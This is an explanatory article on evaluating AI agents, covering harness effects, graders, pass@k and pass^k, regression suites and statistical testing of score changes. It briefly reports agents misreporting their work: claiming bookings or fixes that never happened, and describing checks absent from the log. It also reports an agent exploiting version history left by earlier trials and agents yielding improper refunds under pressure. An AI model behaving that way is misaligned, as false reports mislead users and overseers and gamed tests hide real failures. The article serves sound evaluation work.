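# How tests and traces show whether a change to an AI agent is an improvement

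## What counts as an improvement to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a code editor, a search engine or a booking system, reads the result and picks its next step. Companies use agents to write and repair software, research questions and deal with customers. They keep changing these agents by switching to a newer model, rewording the prompt, adding a tool, managing memory differently or raising the limit on how long the model may reason. Agent evaluation means running an agent on prepared tasks and scoring what it does. Developers use it to decide whether a change made the agent better, and so whether to release the change to users.

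An agent harness is the software around the model, including the prompts, the tools, the memory management and the loop that runs them. It determines how errors get back to the model and when a run stops. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses to measure how much the harness matters. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a public test collection, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 49%. In PI, a sparer harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 30% and GPT-6 Astra solved 60%. One difference is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can leave the model waiting indefinitely. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most calls. On these figures, neither model is better in general. A test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together, and replacing either one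 produces a different agent.

### One booking, from request to grade

A task is a test case with a defined starting point and a success criterion. For example, a task for an airline's booking agent might start with a database that holds a fixed list of flights and customers, and a customer who asks for the cheapest seat from Chicago to Denver on a certain morning. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with exactly one new reservation, on the right flight and charged to the right card. Each attempt at a task is a trial. Developers usually run several trials because model outputs vary from run to run.

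In one trial, the agent searches for flights, asks the customer to confirm and sends the booking request. The booking system returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that the seat is booked. The trace is the full record of the trial: the customer's messages, the model's visible reasoning, each tool call with its result (including the error) and the grade. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which here is a database with no reservation in it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same example to distinguish the trace from the outcome.

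A grader scores the trial. For this task, the grader can be a few lines of code that query the database, but other tasks need a language model or a person to judge the result. An evaluation suite is a set of tasks, with their graders, that a developer runs to measure an agent.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes airline and retail test suites built this way. A language model plays the customer. Code then compares the final database with the one the task's author expected and checks that the agent's replies contained the facts the customer needed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the shop's policy by filing a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

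Agents often claim to have completed work when the database shows otherwise, so a grader that reads only their closing messages would pass some failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed trials from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by their closing messages. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent claimed to have completed an action that it had not. A pattern-matching program assigned these labels, and human readers agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently, but one such domain is too few to show that the checking made the difference. Coding agents also report work they haven't completed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that passed 225 tests, pushed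 a branch and reported "Done", although the pull request it was meant to update tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository.

### The dimensions of "better"

A change to an agent is an improvement if the new version does better than the old one on the same tasks, with the same starting states and graders. Whether it does better depends on what the task's author chose to count. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 once handled a τ²-bench flight booking by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic says the customer got a better solution.

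Success rate is only one measure of improvement. A new version of the booking agent may find the right seat more often but take twice as long, cost three times as much, fail on a request identical to one it handled the day before, or cancel the customer's return flight in the process.

Cost is the easiest of these to measure. A useful measure is cost per success, the total spent on all trials divided by the number that succeeded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies that the total must include failed attempts, recovery and review effort. In the harness comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks; in DeepSeek Harness it cost $19.94 per task and solved 52%. In model fees alone, each solved task cost about $8 in PI and $38 in DeepSeek Harness. The choice is harder with Claude Opus 5. On a suite of 99 professional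 tasks, it cost $323 in PI compared with $498 in OpenHands, but its average score was 50 out of 100 rather than 53. Whether saving about a third of the cost is worth losing three points depends on who is paying and how much the failures cost them.

Spending more on an agent's reasoning does not reliably improve its results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection of more than 21,000 agent runs, in which a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of the runs studied.

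Side effects need separate graders, because an agent can make the right reservation and also make a change that nobody asked for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 507 business tasks, from refunds to insurance claims, with graders that check for missing, wrong and extra changes. A trial passes only if every check passes, so an agent fails if it updates the right customer's record but also changes someone else's.

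An average success rate counts all failures alike, even though an agent that exposes another passenger's data does more damage than one that fails to book a seat. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on consistency, on robustness to faults and rewording, on how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and on safety. It averages the first three scores but treats safety as a hard constraint, which any deterioration violates. Safety is left out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look excellent in an average.

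The same study found that these qualities do not improve together. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

A change can improve one measure and worsen another, so a developer who looks at the results first can nearly always find a measure that improved. Developers can avoid this by writing down beforehand which gains the change is for and which losses are acceptable. For the booking agent, they might require that success rises, cost per booking grows by up to a fifth, and no trial touches another customer's record. A release gate is a rule that stops a change from shipping unless it meets set requirements of this kind. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues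 (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the organisation deploying the agent is best placed to set such tolerances, since it knows its customers and its regulators. Descript, a company whose agent edits video, built its evaluations around three demands, quoted by Anthropic: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

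Consistency takes a little mathematics. The usual headline figure, pass@1, is the probability that a single trial succeeds, averaged over the tasks in the suite. Two other measures describe repeated trials at the same task:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k trials succeed.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularized pass@k, building on earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. The paper's model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where one lucky success among many attempts is of little use.

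If an agent succeeds at a given task with probability p, and its trials are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the figure for the suite is the average over its tasks. With k = 1 both formulas reduce to p.

Suppose Version A of an agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task, while Version B always succeeds on 75% of the tasks and always fails the rest. For Version A, the chance that all three attempts at a task succeed (pass^3) is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 98%. For Version B, both figures are 75%.

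| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 98% | 75% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 75% |

Among all agents with a pass@1 of 75%, Version A has the lowest possible pass^3 and the highest possible pass@3, while Version B has the highest possible pass^3 and the lowest possible pass@3. The suite's average alone is therefore not enough to calculate either measure. Cubing 75% gives the correct pass^3 for Version A but is wrong by 33 points for Version B.

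In practice p is unknown, and developers estimate it from repeated trials. If a task has had n trials, of which c succeeded, the standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the booking agent succeeds in 15 of 20 trials. There are 1,140 ways to pick three of those trials; 455 of them contain only successes and 10 contain only failures. The estimates are therefore 40% for pass^3 and 99% for pass@3. The simpler method, putting the measured success rate of 75% straight into the first pair of formulas, is biased, as Chen and colleagues show for pass@k. Both estimates also assume that earlier trials leave the world unchanged for later ones, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes explicit. If the first trial takes the last seat to Denver and nobody resets the database,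 the second trial is a different task.

Real agents fall at quite different points between the extremes. Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and measured a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5% for Claude Opus 5. If Claude Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^20 would have been well under 0.1%, so it is much closer to Version B. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.4% and a pass^20 of 10.9%. It solved about a tenth of the tasks in every trial, about a tenth in none, and nearly four fifths in only some trials.

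The better version for a product depends on whether there is a reliable way to tell if an attempt succeeded. A coding tool with good tests can run Version A three times and keep the attempt that passes, which raises the success rate from 75% to 98% at up to three times the cost. Without a reliable check, someone still has to find the good attempt among the bad. A booking agent can't use this approach, because three attempts may leave the customer with three reservations.

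Version B is preferable for the airline because it always fails on the same requests. Once the developer has found out which ones, the agent can pass them to staff and complete all the others every time. Under Version A, no request is safe to leave unattended. Pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task, so it doesn't apply to a traveller who brings three unrelated requests. That traveller has the same 42% chance of seeing all three done under either version. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful to somebody who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

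### From a score to a decision

Suppose the new version of the booking agent scores five points higher than the old one on a test. To ship it on that evidence, the developer has to infer that the scores reflect what the two versions can do, that abilities shown in the test will be useful to real customers, and that the change caused the difference.

An agent's score does not reliably show its ability when the test is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined the traces of 13 agents on the airline part of τ-bench and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Some expected answers contradicted the airline's own policy, so agents lost marks for following it. Removing the 25 tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was expected because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, but the researchers also checked each suspect task by hand.

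Even an accurate measure of an agent's ability can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues looked separately at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers learn to insist would get very different results from the two models, which their pass^5 scores don't show.

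Calling a change to an agent an improvement because its score rose assumes that the change caused the rise, but chance alone can produce a gap of a few points, and so can the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the limits on computing resources. The success rate was six points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and part from approaches that strict limits rule out, such as installing large software packages.

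A defect in the harness can mislead in the same way. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, who tested a newer model on data-analysis tasks and found that it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. The traces showed that the newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared. The difference in scores was real, but most of it came from how the two models' habits interacted with a bug that customers would never have encountered.

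## What do unit tests, evaluations and regression suites each check?

A unit test runs one small piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers of ordinary software write many unit tests, fewer tests of how the pieces work together, and fewer still of the whole program. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) apply this "test pyramid" to agents, with many fast tests at the bottom and slower tests that give more confidence at the top. For an agent, the layers from bottom to top are unit tests of the harness code, behavioural checks on a single step, and end-to-end tasks graded on the outcome.

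### Testing the code, the step and the whole task

A model replies in text, and the harness must parse that text as either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. The parser in LangChain, a framework for building agents, expected replies in a fixed format. When one model wrote "Assistant, how can I help you today?", the parser raised an error and the agent crashed. A unit test for this bug gives the parser that sentence and checks that the parser returns it as an ordinary message. The test needs no model, runs in milliseconds and gives the same result every time. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 255 bugs of this type, which appear only when the harness mishandles a particular model reply.

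Developers can test larger parts of the harness by scripting a fake model or replaying a recording of a real one. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a tool that stores the model's replies from one run and returns them when the harness sends the same requests again. Such a test can reveal bugs in the harness, but not how a new model would behave, because no model runs during the test.

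Unit tests can catch harness bugs that don't affect the agent's results. Browser Use, an agent that operates web pages, saves a history of its actions and masks passwords and keys in it. The masking code skipped values in a list inside another list, so a secret there stayed readable in the saved file. The agent could still complete its task, so a grader that checked only the outcome would pass it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) found the bug with a generated unit test that planted a fake key and searched the saved file for it.

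A harness that passes all its unit tests may still have many faults, partly because much harness code goes untested. Xiong and colleagues studied ten widely used agents and found that the developers' tests ran an average of 44% of the lines that depend on model output. When the researchers inserted small faults into that code, the tests caught 34% of them. The rate ranged from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable tools for producing realistic fake replies. The researchers' own test generator found 88 previously unknown bugs, but it caught only 43 of 250 past bugs, even when told which functions to test.

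A behavioural check runs the real model and tests for one observable action. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) gives an example from Google. An agent is asked about the weather in Mountain View, and the test passes if the agent's tool calls include a web search. For an airline's agent, the equivalent is to ask whether a ticket is refundable and check that the agent looked up the policy before answering. An agent that answers from memory may well be right and so pass a test of the answer alone, but it would give customers the old rule after the airline changed its policy.

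Mullen and Gunderman recommend these checks because a score on a large public test can change by a few points without showing why. The checks are still uncommon. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that conventional regression tests dominate in agent projects, while tests of tool use over several steps are much less systematic. One obstacle is that general-purpose test frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in way to examine a sequence of tool calls (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Google's weather test runs in PyTest only because the agent's software provides a list of the tools the agent called.

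End-to-end tasks catch faults that develop over a long run. In one case from Chen, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had edited several files when the harness condensed the conversation to save space. The summary left out the edits, so the model drew up a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user. A unit test could still pass because the summary was short and well formed, and a behavioural check could pass because the plan was sensible. To expose the fault, a test needs a task long enough to trigger the condensing and a grader that inspects the finished files. Of the 255 bugs, 108 were silent like this one, meaning that the agent seemed to work normally and no error or warning appeared.

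### Code, models and people as graders

Anthropic compares three types of grader, which a developer can combine in one task. For a refund request, they might divide the work like this:

| Grader | What it checks | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The database contains one refund of the right amount | Fast, cheap and repeatable | Rejects valid results that its author didn't foresee |
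| LLM judge | The agent explained the decision clearly | Can assess open-ended answers | Varies between runs, costs more than code and needs checking against people |
| Person | An experienced member of staff would have decided the same way | Closest to expert judgement | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, using LLM judges where the task needs them, and having people mainly check the other graders. Code graders can still be wrong. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, one marked 96.12 as wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the test and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

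An LLM judge does better with a narrow question. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, such as tone or accuracy, and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing.

When a task has several graders, the developer can require the agent to pass all of them or combine their results into a weighted score. A weighted score gives partial credit, so it can distinguish an agent that verified the customer but failed to send the refund from one that failed immediately. But points for a friendly tone can also offset a missing refund, so a weighted score is better suited to tracking progress than to deciding on a release.

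### Capability evals and regression suites

A capability eval is a suite of tasks that the agent often fails, and developers use it to see progress. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent should nearly always pass, and developers use it to catch regressions, which are things that work less well after a change than before it. Anthropic recommends that a capability eval start with a low pass rate and that a regression suite stay close to 100%.

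The pass rates are at opposite ends because a surprising result carries more information. Suppose the booking agent passes a task 99% of the time and a change cuts that to 50%. Failures become 50 times as likely, so even one is a strong warning. If a change cuts the pass rate from 50% to 25%, failures become only one and a half times as likely, so one failure is weak evidence of harm. Likewise, a success is the strongest evidence of improvement on a task that the agent used to fail.

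Once the agent has improved enough to pass a capability eval task reliably, the task can no longer show much progress, so the developer moves it to the regression suite. Anthropic calls this step graduation. Moving a task too early causes false alarms. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three trials in a row. If the developer moves the task on that evidence, the agent will still fail it in about one run out of five, even if nothing has broken.

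Mixing the two kinds of task in one suite also causes trouble. Docker's *Evaluation* documents a release gate that compares average scores with an earlier run's. If a developer adds a task that the agent can't yet do, the average falls and the gate can block a release even though the agent hasn't got worse. Descript, the video-editing company, runs separate suites for measuring quality and catching regressions.

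### Building a suite step by step

In January 2026 Anthropic set out a procedure for building a suite from nothing. Applied to the booking agent, its main steps are:

1. Collect 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures. Bug reports, support requests and the checks that developers already make by hand are good sources. One task might recreate the conversation in which the agent announced a booking that the system had rejected. A small suite is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects.
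2. Write success criteria that two experts would apply in the same way. "Handle the cancellation well" is too vague; "cancel the Denver flight, keep the return flight and refund $140 to the original card" is clear. The task must also mention everything that the grader checks. If it asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader looks in one particular folder, a capable agent can fail.
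3. Make a reference solution, a worked answer that passes every grader. It proves that the task is possible and that the graders work. When a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the usual cause is a broken task.
4. Include cases where the behaviour should not occur. To test when Claude searches the web, Anthropic used questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A suite with only valid refund requests would give full marks to an agent that refunds everybody.
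5. Start every trial in a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.
6. Read traces from many trials to see whether the grades are fair. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions lost marks.
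7. Watch for saturation, the point at which scores are so high that the suite can no longer show improvement. The code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until it replaced its short coding tests with longer tasks, where the gains were visible.

A suite of 50 tasks has limited precision. If each task is run once, a single changed result moves the score by two percentage points. Anthropic expects mature agents to need larger and harder suites because later changes bring smaller gains.

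### Checking for sameness or for correctness

Developers can also build tests by saving real conversations. Docker's *Evals* describes an early version of this method, in which a tool sends the saved user messages to the changed agent and compares its behaviour with the original. One score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the agent called the same tools in the same order. Another, ROUGE-1, uses the same range and measures how many words the two replies share. In Docker's sample output, the agent scores 1.0 for its tool calls and 0.45 for its wording, which means it made the same tool calls but worded its reply differently.

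These scores measure "consistency, not correctness", in Docker's words. Suppose a developer saves the conversation in which the booking agent wrongly told a customer that the seat was booked. A new version of the agent that repeats the mistake word for word gets a perfect score, and one that says the booking failed gets a lower score. When the score is low, the developer should compare the two conversations and decide which is better. For that reason, Docker advises against using the scores to choose between versions of an agent.

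Docker's later tool adds tests of correctness. In its example, a user asks how many files are in a folder, and the reply passes if an LLM judge agrees that it mentions exactly two files and names them. Code can check other conditions, such as whether the reply contains a certain phrase or the run stayed under a cost limit. Docker's tool still compares the agent's tool calls with the recorded ones, so an agent that counts the files correctly by another method can score lower on that comparison.

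Tests that check whether behaviour has stayed the same are easy to create because nobody has to write down the right answer. They work well for changes that should have no visible effect, such as reorganising the harness code. When a change is meant to alter the agent's behaviour, only a test that checks for correct behaviour can show whether it succeeded.

### Judging regressions on groups of cases

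Docker's release gate blocks any change that makes a previously passing test fail, however much tolerance the developer allows on the averages. This rule produces false alarms with agents, though it makes sense for ordinary software. If a suite has 100 tasks and the agent passes each one 99% of the time, there is about a 63% chance that at least one previously passing task will fail on the next run, even if nobody has changed anything. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking changes based on single runs and prefer to track pass rates over large batches.

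An overall pass rate can hide a serious loss. Suppose a new version of the booking agent passes 166 of 200 tasks, up from 160, but its passes on the 20 refund tasks fall from 18 to 10. The overall pass rate has risen by three percentage points, even though the agent has become much worse at refunds. Ma, Yang and Kästner argued in 2024 that developers should look for regressions in groups of related cases, known as slices. Comparing slices rather than single cases makes one odd result matter less, while still showing which behaviour got worse.

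*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automated this idea for an agent that repairs software, using the 500 issues in the public test SWE-bench Verified. The program first runs the old version of the agent on every issue and calculates ten measures of how it worked, such as the share of steps it spent on testing and how often it edited the same file. A search algorithm then sorts the issues into groups of 5 to 19, favouring groups in which the agent worked in similar ways and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed.

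The researchers compared the old and new versions for four changes. They counted a group as regressed if its failure rate rose at all.

| Change | Success rate before | Success rate after | Regressed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Prompt: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
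| Prompt: new format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The overall score rose after three of the changes, but each time some groups of issues got worse. Some of this is probably due to chance. If the old version solved all five issues in a group, a single new failure counts as a regression, but the old version might also fail one of them if it were run again.

CASPER is also meant to find the regressed groups without re-running the whole suite. It runs the new version on one to four issues from each group, compares the results and the agent's behaviour with the earlier run, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have regressed. The researchers measured what share of the regressed groups a developer would find while working down the list. Averaged over the whole list, CASPER's ranking scored 8% to 49% higher on this measure than a random order, and 37% to 46% higher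 when it ran four issues per group.

Those gains are less impressive than they sound, because the developer has to run 208 of the 500 issues, four from each of 52 groups, before looking at anything. The baseline is also a random order, which ignores the new results. A stronger baseline would rank the groups by how many of the re-run issues had newly failed, which would show whether the behavioural measures add anything. The study covers only software repair, and Muse and colleagues say that other kinds of agent would need different measures.

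Grouping tasks is useful even without CASPER's ranking. An airline can group its tasks by type of request and set a limit on how far the pass rate for refunds or cancellations may fall. Blocking a release on a single failure still makes sense for unit tests, which give the same result every time, and for events that should never happen, such as showing one passenger's data to another.

### Grading the path or the outcome

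A grader can check the steps an agent took as well as its result. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. For example, an agent may do the job equally well whether it looks up the customer or the flight first. A test that requires one order penalises agents that use the other, and a newer model is likely to lose marks just for working differently.

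A test that checks only the outcome can miss faults in how the agent reached it. If the agent sends a refund to the right card without checking who asked for it, the database looks correct, but the same omission could later let a thief get a refund. The example refund task in Anthropic's guide therefore requires a call to an identity-checking tool, although Anthropic says in the same guide that it is often better to grade the result than the steps taken to reach it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* describes a similar check that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, avoids destructive shell commands.

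The two positions are compatible if the developer asks whether anyone would object to a step even when the result was right. An airline would object if the agent gave a refund without an identity check or opened another customer's record, but it wouldn't care which search the agent ran first. Path grading is right for steps that a policy requires or forbids, and for cases like the weather question, where an agent can reach the correct answer by luck. It also suits claims the agent makes about its own work. In one of the Codex cases that Chen, Chen and colleagues describe, the agent reported a series of checks in the browser, but the log contained no such tool calls. For everything else, grading the outcome is fairer.

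A path check should require as little as possible. For the refund, it only needs to confirm that a successful identity check came at some point before the payment. If it only checked that both calls occurred, it would pass an agent that paid first and verified afterwards.

The harness can enforce some of these rules, so the evaluation doesn't have to check for violations. If the refund tool can't run until the identity check has succeeded, the agent can't skip that step, and a unit test can confirm that the block works. The behavioural check then only has to show that the agent verifies the customer promptly instead of repeatedly running into the block.

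## How many runs does it take to tell a gain from chance?

A developer rewords the prompt of a coding agent, then runs the old and new versions once each on the same 500 tasks. The old version solves 300 (60%) and the new one 315 (63%). The new version solves 40 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 25 that the old one solves. The developer needs to know whether the new prompt is better or the gain of 15 tasks is luck.

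### Two sources of variation

Each score depends partly on which 500 tasks the developer chose and partly on how each trial happened to go. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a suite has n tasks and the agent tries each one K times, the variance of its average score is

variance = (V_tasks + V_trials / K) / n

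V_tasks measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. V_trials measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task, averaged over the tasks. Running more trials per task shrinks only the V_trials term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

Suppose the agent's success rates across tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. V_tasks is then 1/12 and V_trials is 1/6. Compared with one trial per task, two trials cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

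A coding agent's score varies a lot from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). It ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

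The scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make the runs identical. They varied because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a model's output. In one pair of these runs, the model's first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were the same and the next differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since it changes the agent's behaviour and can increase V_tasks.

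Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for a typical combination, a developer needs 9 full runs of each version to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures allow only for variation between trials, so that many runs can show that a version is better at those 500 tasks, but not that it is better at others like them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would never change the result, but a different set of 100 questions easily could.

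### Comparing the versions task by task

The standard error of a score is the square root of its variance, and is roughly how far the score tends to fall from its true value. For pass-or-fail tasks run once each, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. That is about 2.2 points for each version of the coding agent. If the two versions had run on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the new prompt's effect would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 9.

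But both versions ran on the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and has much less effect on the difference between them. To take advantage of this, the developer compares the results task by task:

| | New version solves it | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves it | 275 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 160 |

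If each newly solved task counts as +1, each newly broken task as −1 and the rest as 0, the average is still 3 points. Its variance is now (65/500 − 0.03²)/500, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The confidence interval narrows to between −0.1 and +6.1 points.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With b newly broken and c newly solved tasks, the test statistic is

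(c − b)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 3.46

Equally good versions would produce a value at least this large about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so the gain is just short of significant. With the same proportions on 2,000 tasks, 160 would be newly solved and 100 newly broken. The statistic would then be 13.8 (p ≈ 0.0002), and the confidence interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6 points.

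The 0.05 threshold deserves little weight in close cases, because the choice of formula can decide whether a result falls below it. The formula above is an approximation, and an exact coin-toss calculation for the 500 tasks gives a p of about 0.08. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives p = 0.049 for that gap, and the exact test gives p = 0.054.

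Pairing needs no extra runs, only a saved result for every task. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. When only the averages are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which would be 2.2 points here. The actual figure is lower because two versions of one agent agree more often than two unrelated models do.

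The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many tasks the change fixes and breaks. If it fixes 15 tasks and breaks 5, the exact p-value is 0.04. If it fixes 60 and breaks 50, the net gain is still ten tasks, but the p-value is 0.39. *The Regression Tax* (2026) therefore reports gains and regressions separately. It tests whether libraries of "skills", which are reusable instructions for an agent, help with 486 office tasks.

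### Which tasks did the change break?

The new prompt may not have harmed the 25 newly broken tasks, because a task can switch from pass to fail by chance, as *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) warns. Suppose the old version has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 400. If the developer ran it twice, about 25 tasks would go from pass to fail and another 25 from fail to pass. So the new prompt may have fixed 15 tasks and harmed none.

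A few extra trials don't solve the problem. If the developer runs each version three times and counts the tasks whose average score fell, about 34 of the 100 coin-toss tasks will look harmed, even with no real change. Three trials produce fewer ties than one, so more tasks appear to get better or worse. A better check is to run both versions many more times on the 25 suspect tasks and ignore the original results. The developer picked those tasks because the old version had passed them, so counting those passes would favour the old version.

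Extra trials make the overall comparison more precise. If the 100 coin-toss tasks account for all the variation between trials, running each version five times on each task cuts the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.0. Even unlimited trials would leave it at nearly 0.8, about the same as running each version once on 2,000 different tasks. New tasks are a better use of computing time than extra trials, but they take work to write.

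### Related tasks count for less

The standard errors so far assume that the tasks are independent. If ten tasks come from the same code repository, a prompt that helps with one may help with all ten, so together they provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

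When clusters are equal in size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks in each cluster and r is the correlation between their results. Suppose the 500 coding tasks come from 50 repositories, ten from each, and the changes in score within a repository have a correlation of 0.1. The factor is 1.9, which raises the paired standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points and makes the gain of 3 points much less convincing.

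Repeated trials of the same task also form a cluster. Five trials of each of 500 tasks are not 2,500 independent results, so the developer should average each task's five results before calculating the standard error.

### Why small regressions are hard to detect

Before running a test, a developer can calculate how many tasks it needs. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a paired comparison with one trial per task, the number is

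n ≈ 7.85 × (share of tasks that change − difference²) / difference²

In the coding example, 13% of tasks changed. If that share stays the same, the formula gives these figures:

| True difference | Tasks needed | Chance that 500 tasks detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 88% |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 46% |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 24% |
| 1 point | 10,200 | 9% |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. A suite of 500 tasks would miss a real loss of 3 points more often than not, and would nearly always miss a loss of 1 point. Several such losses in a row could make an agent much worse without any one of them showing up in a test.

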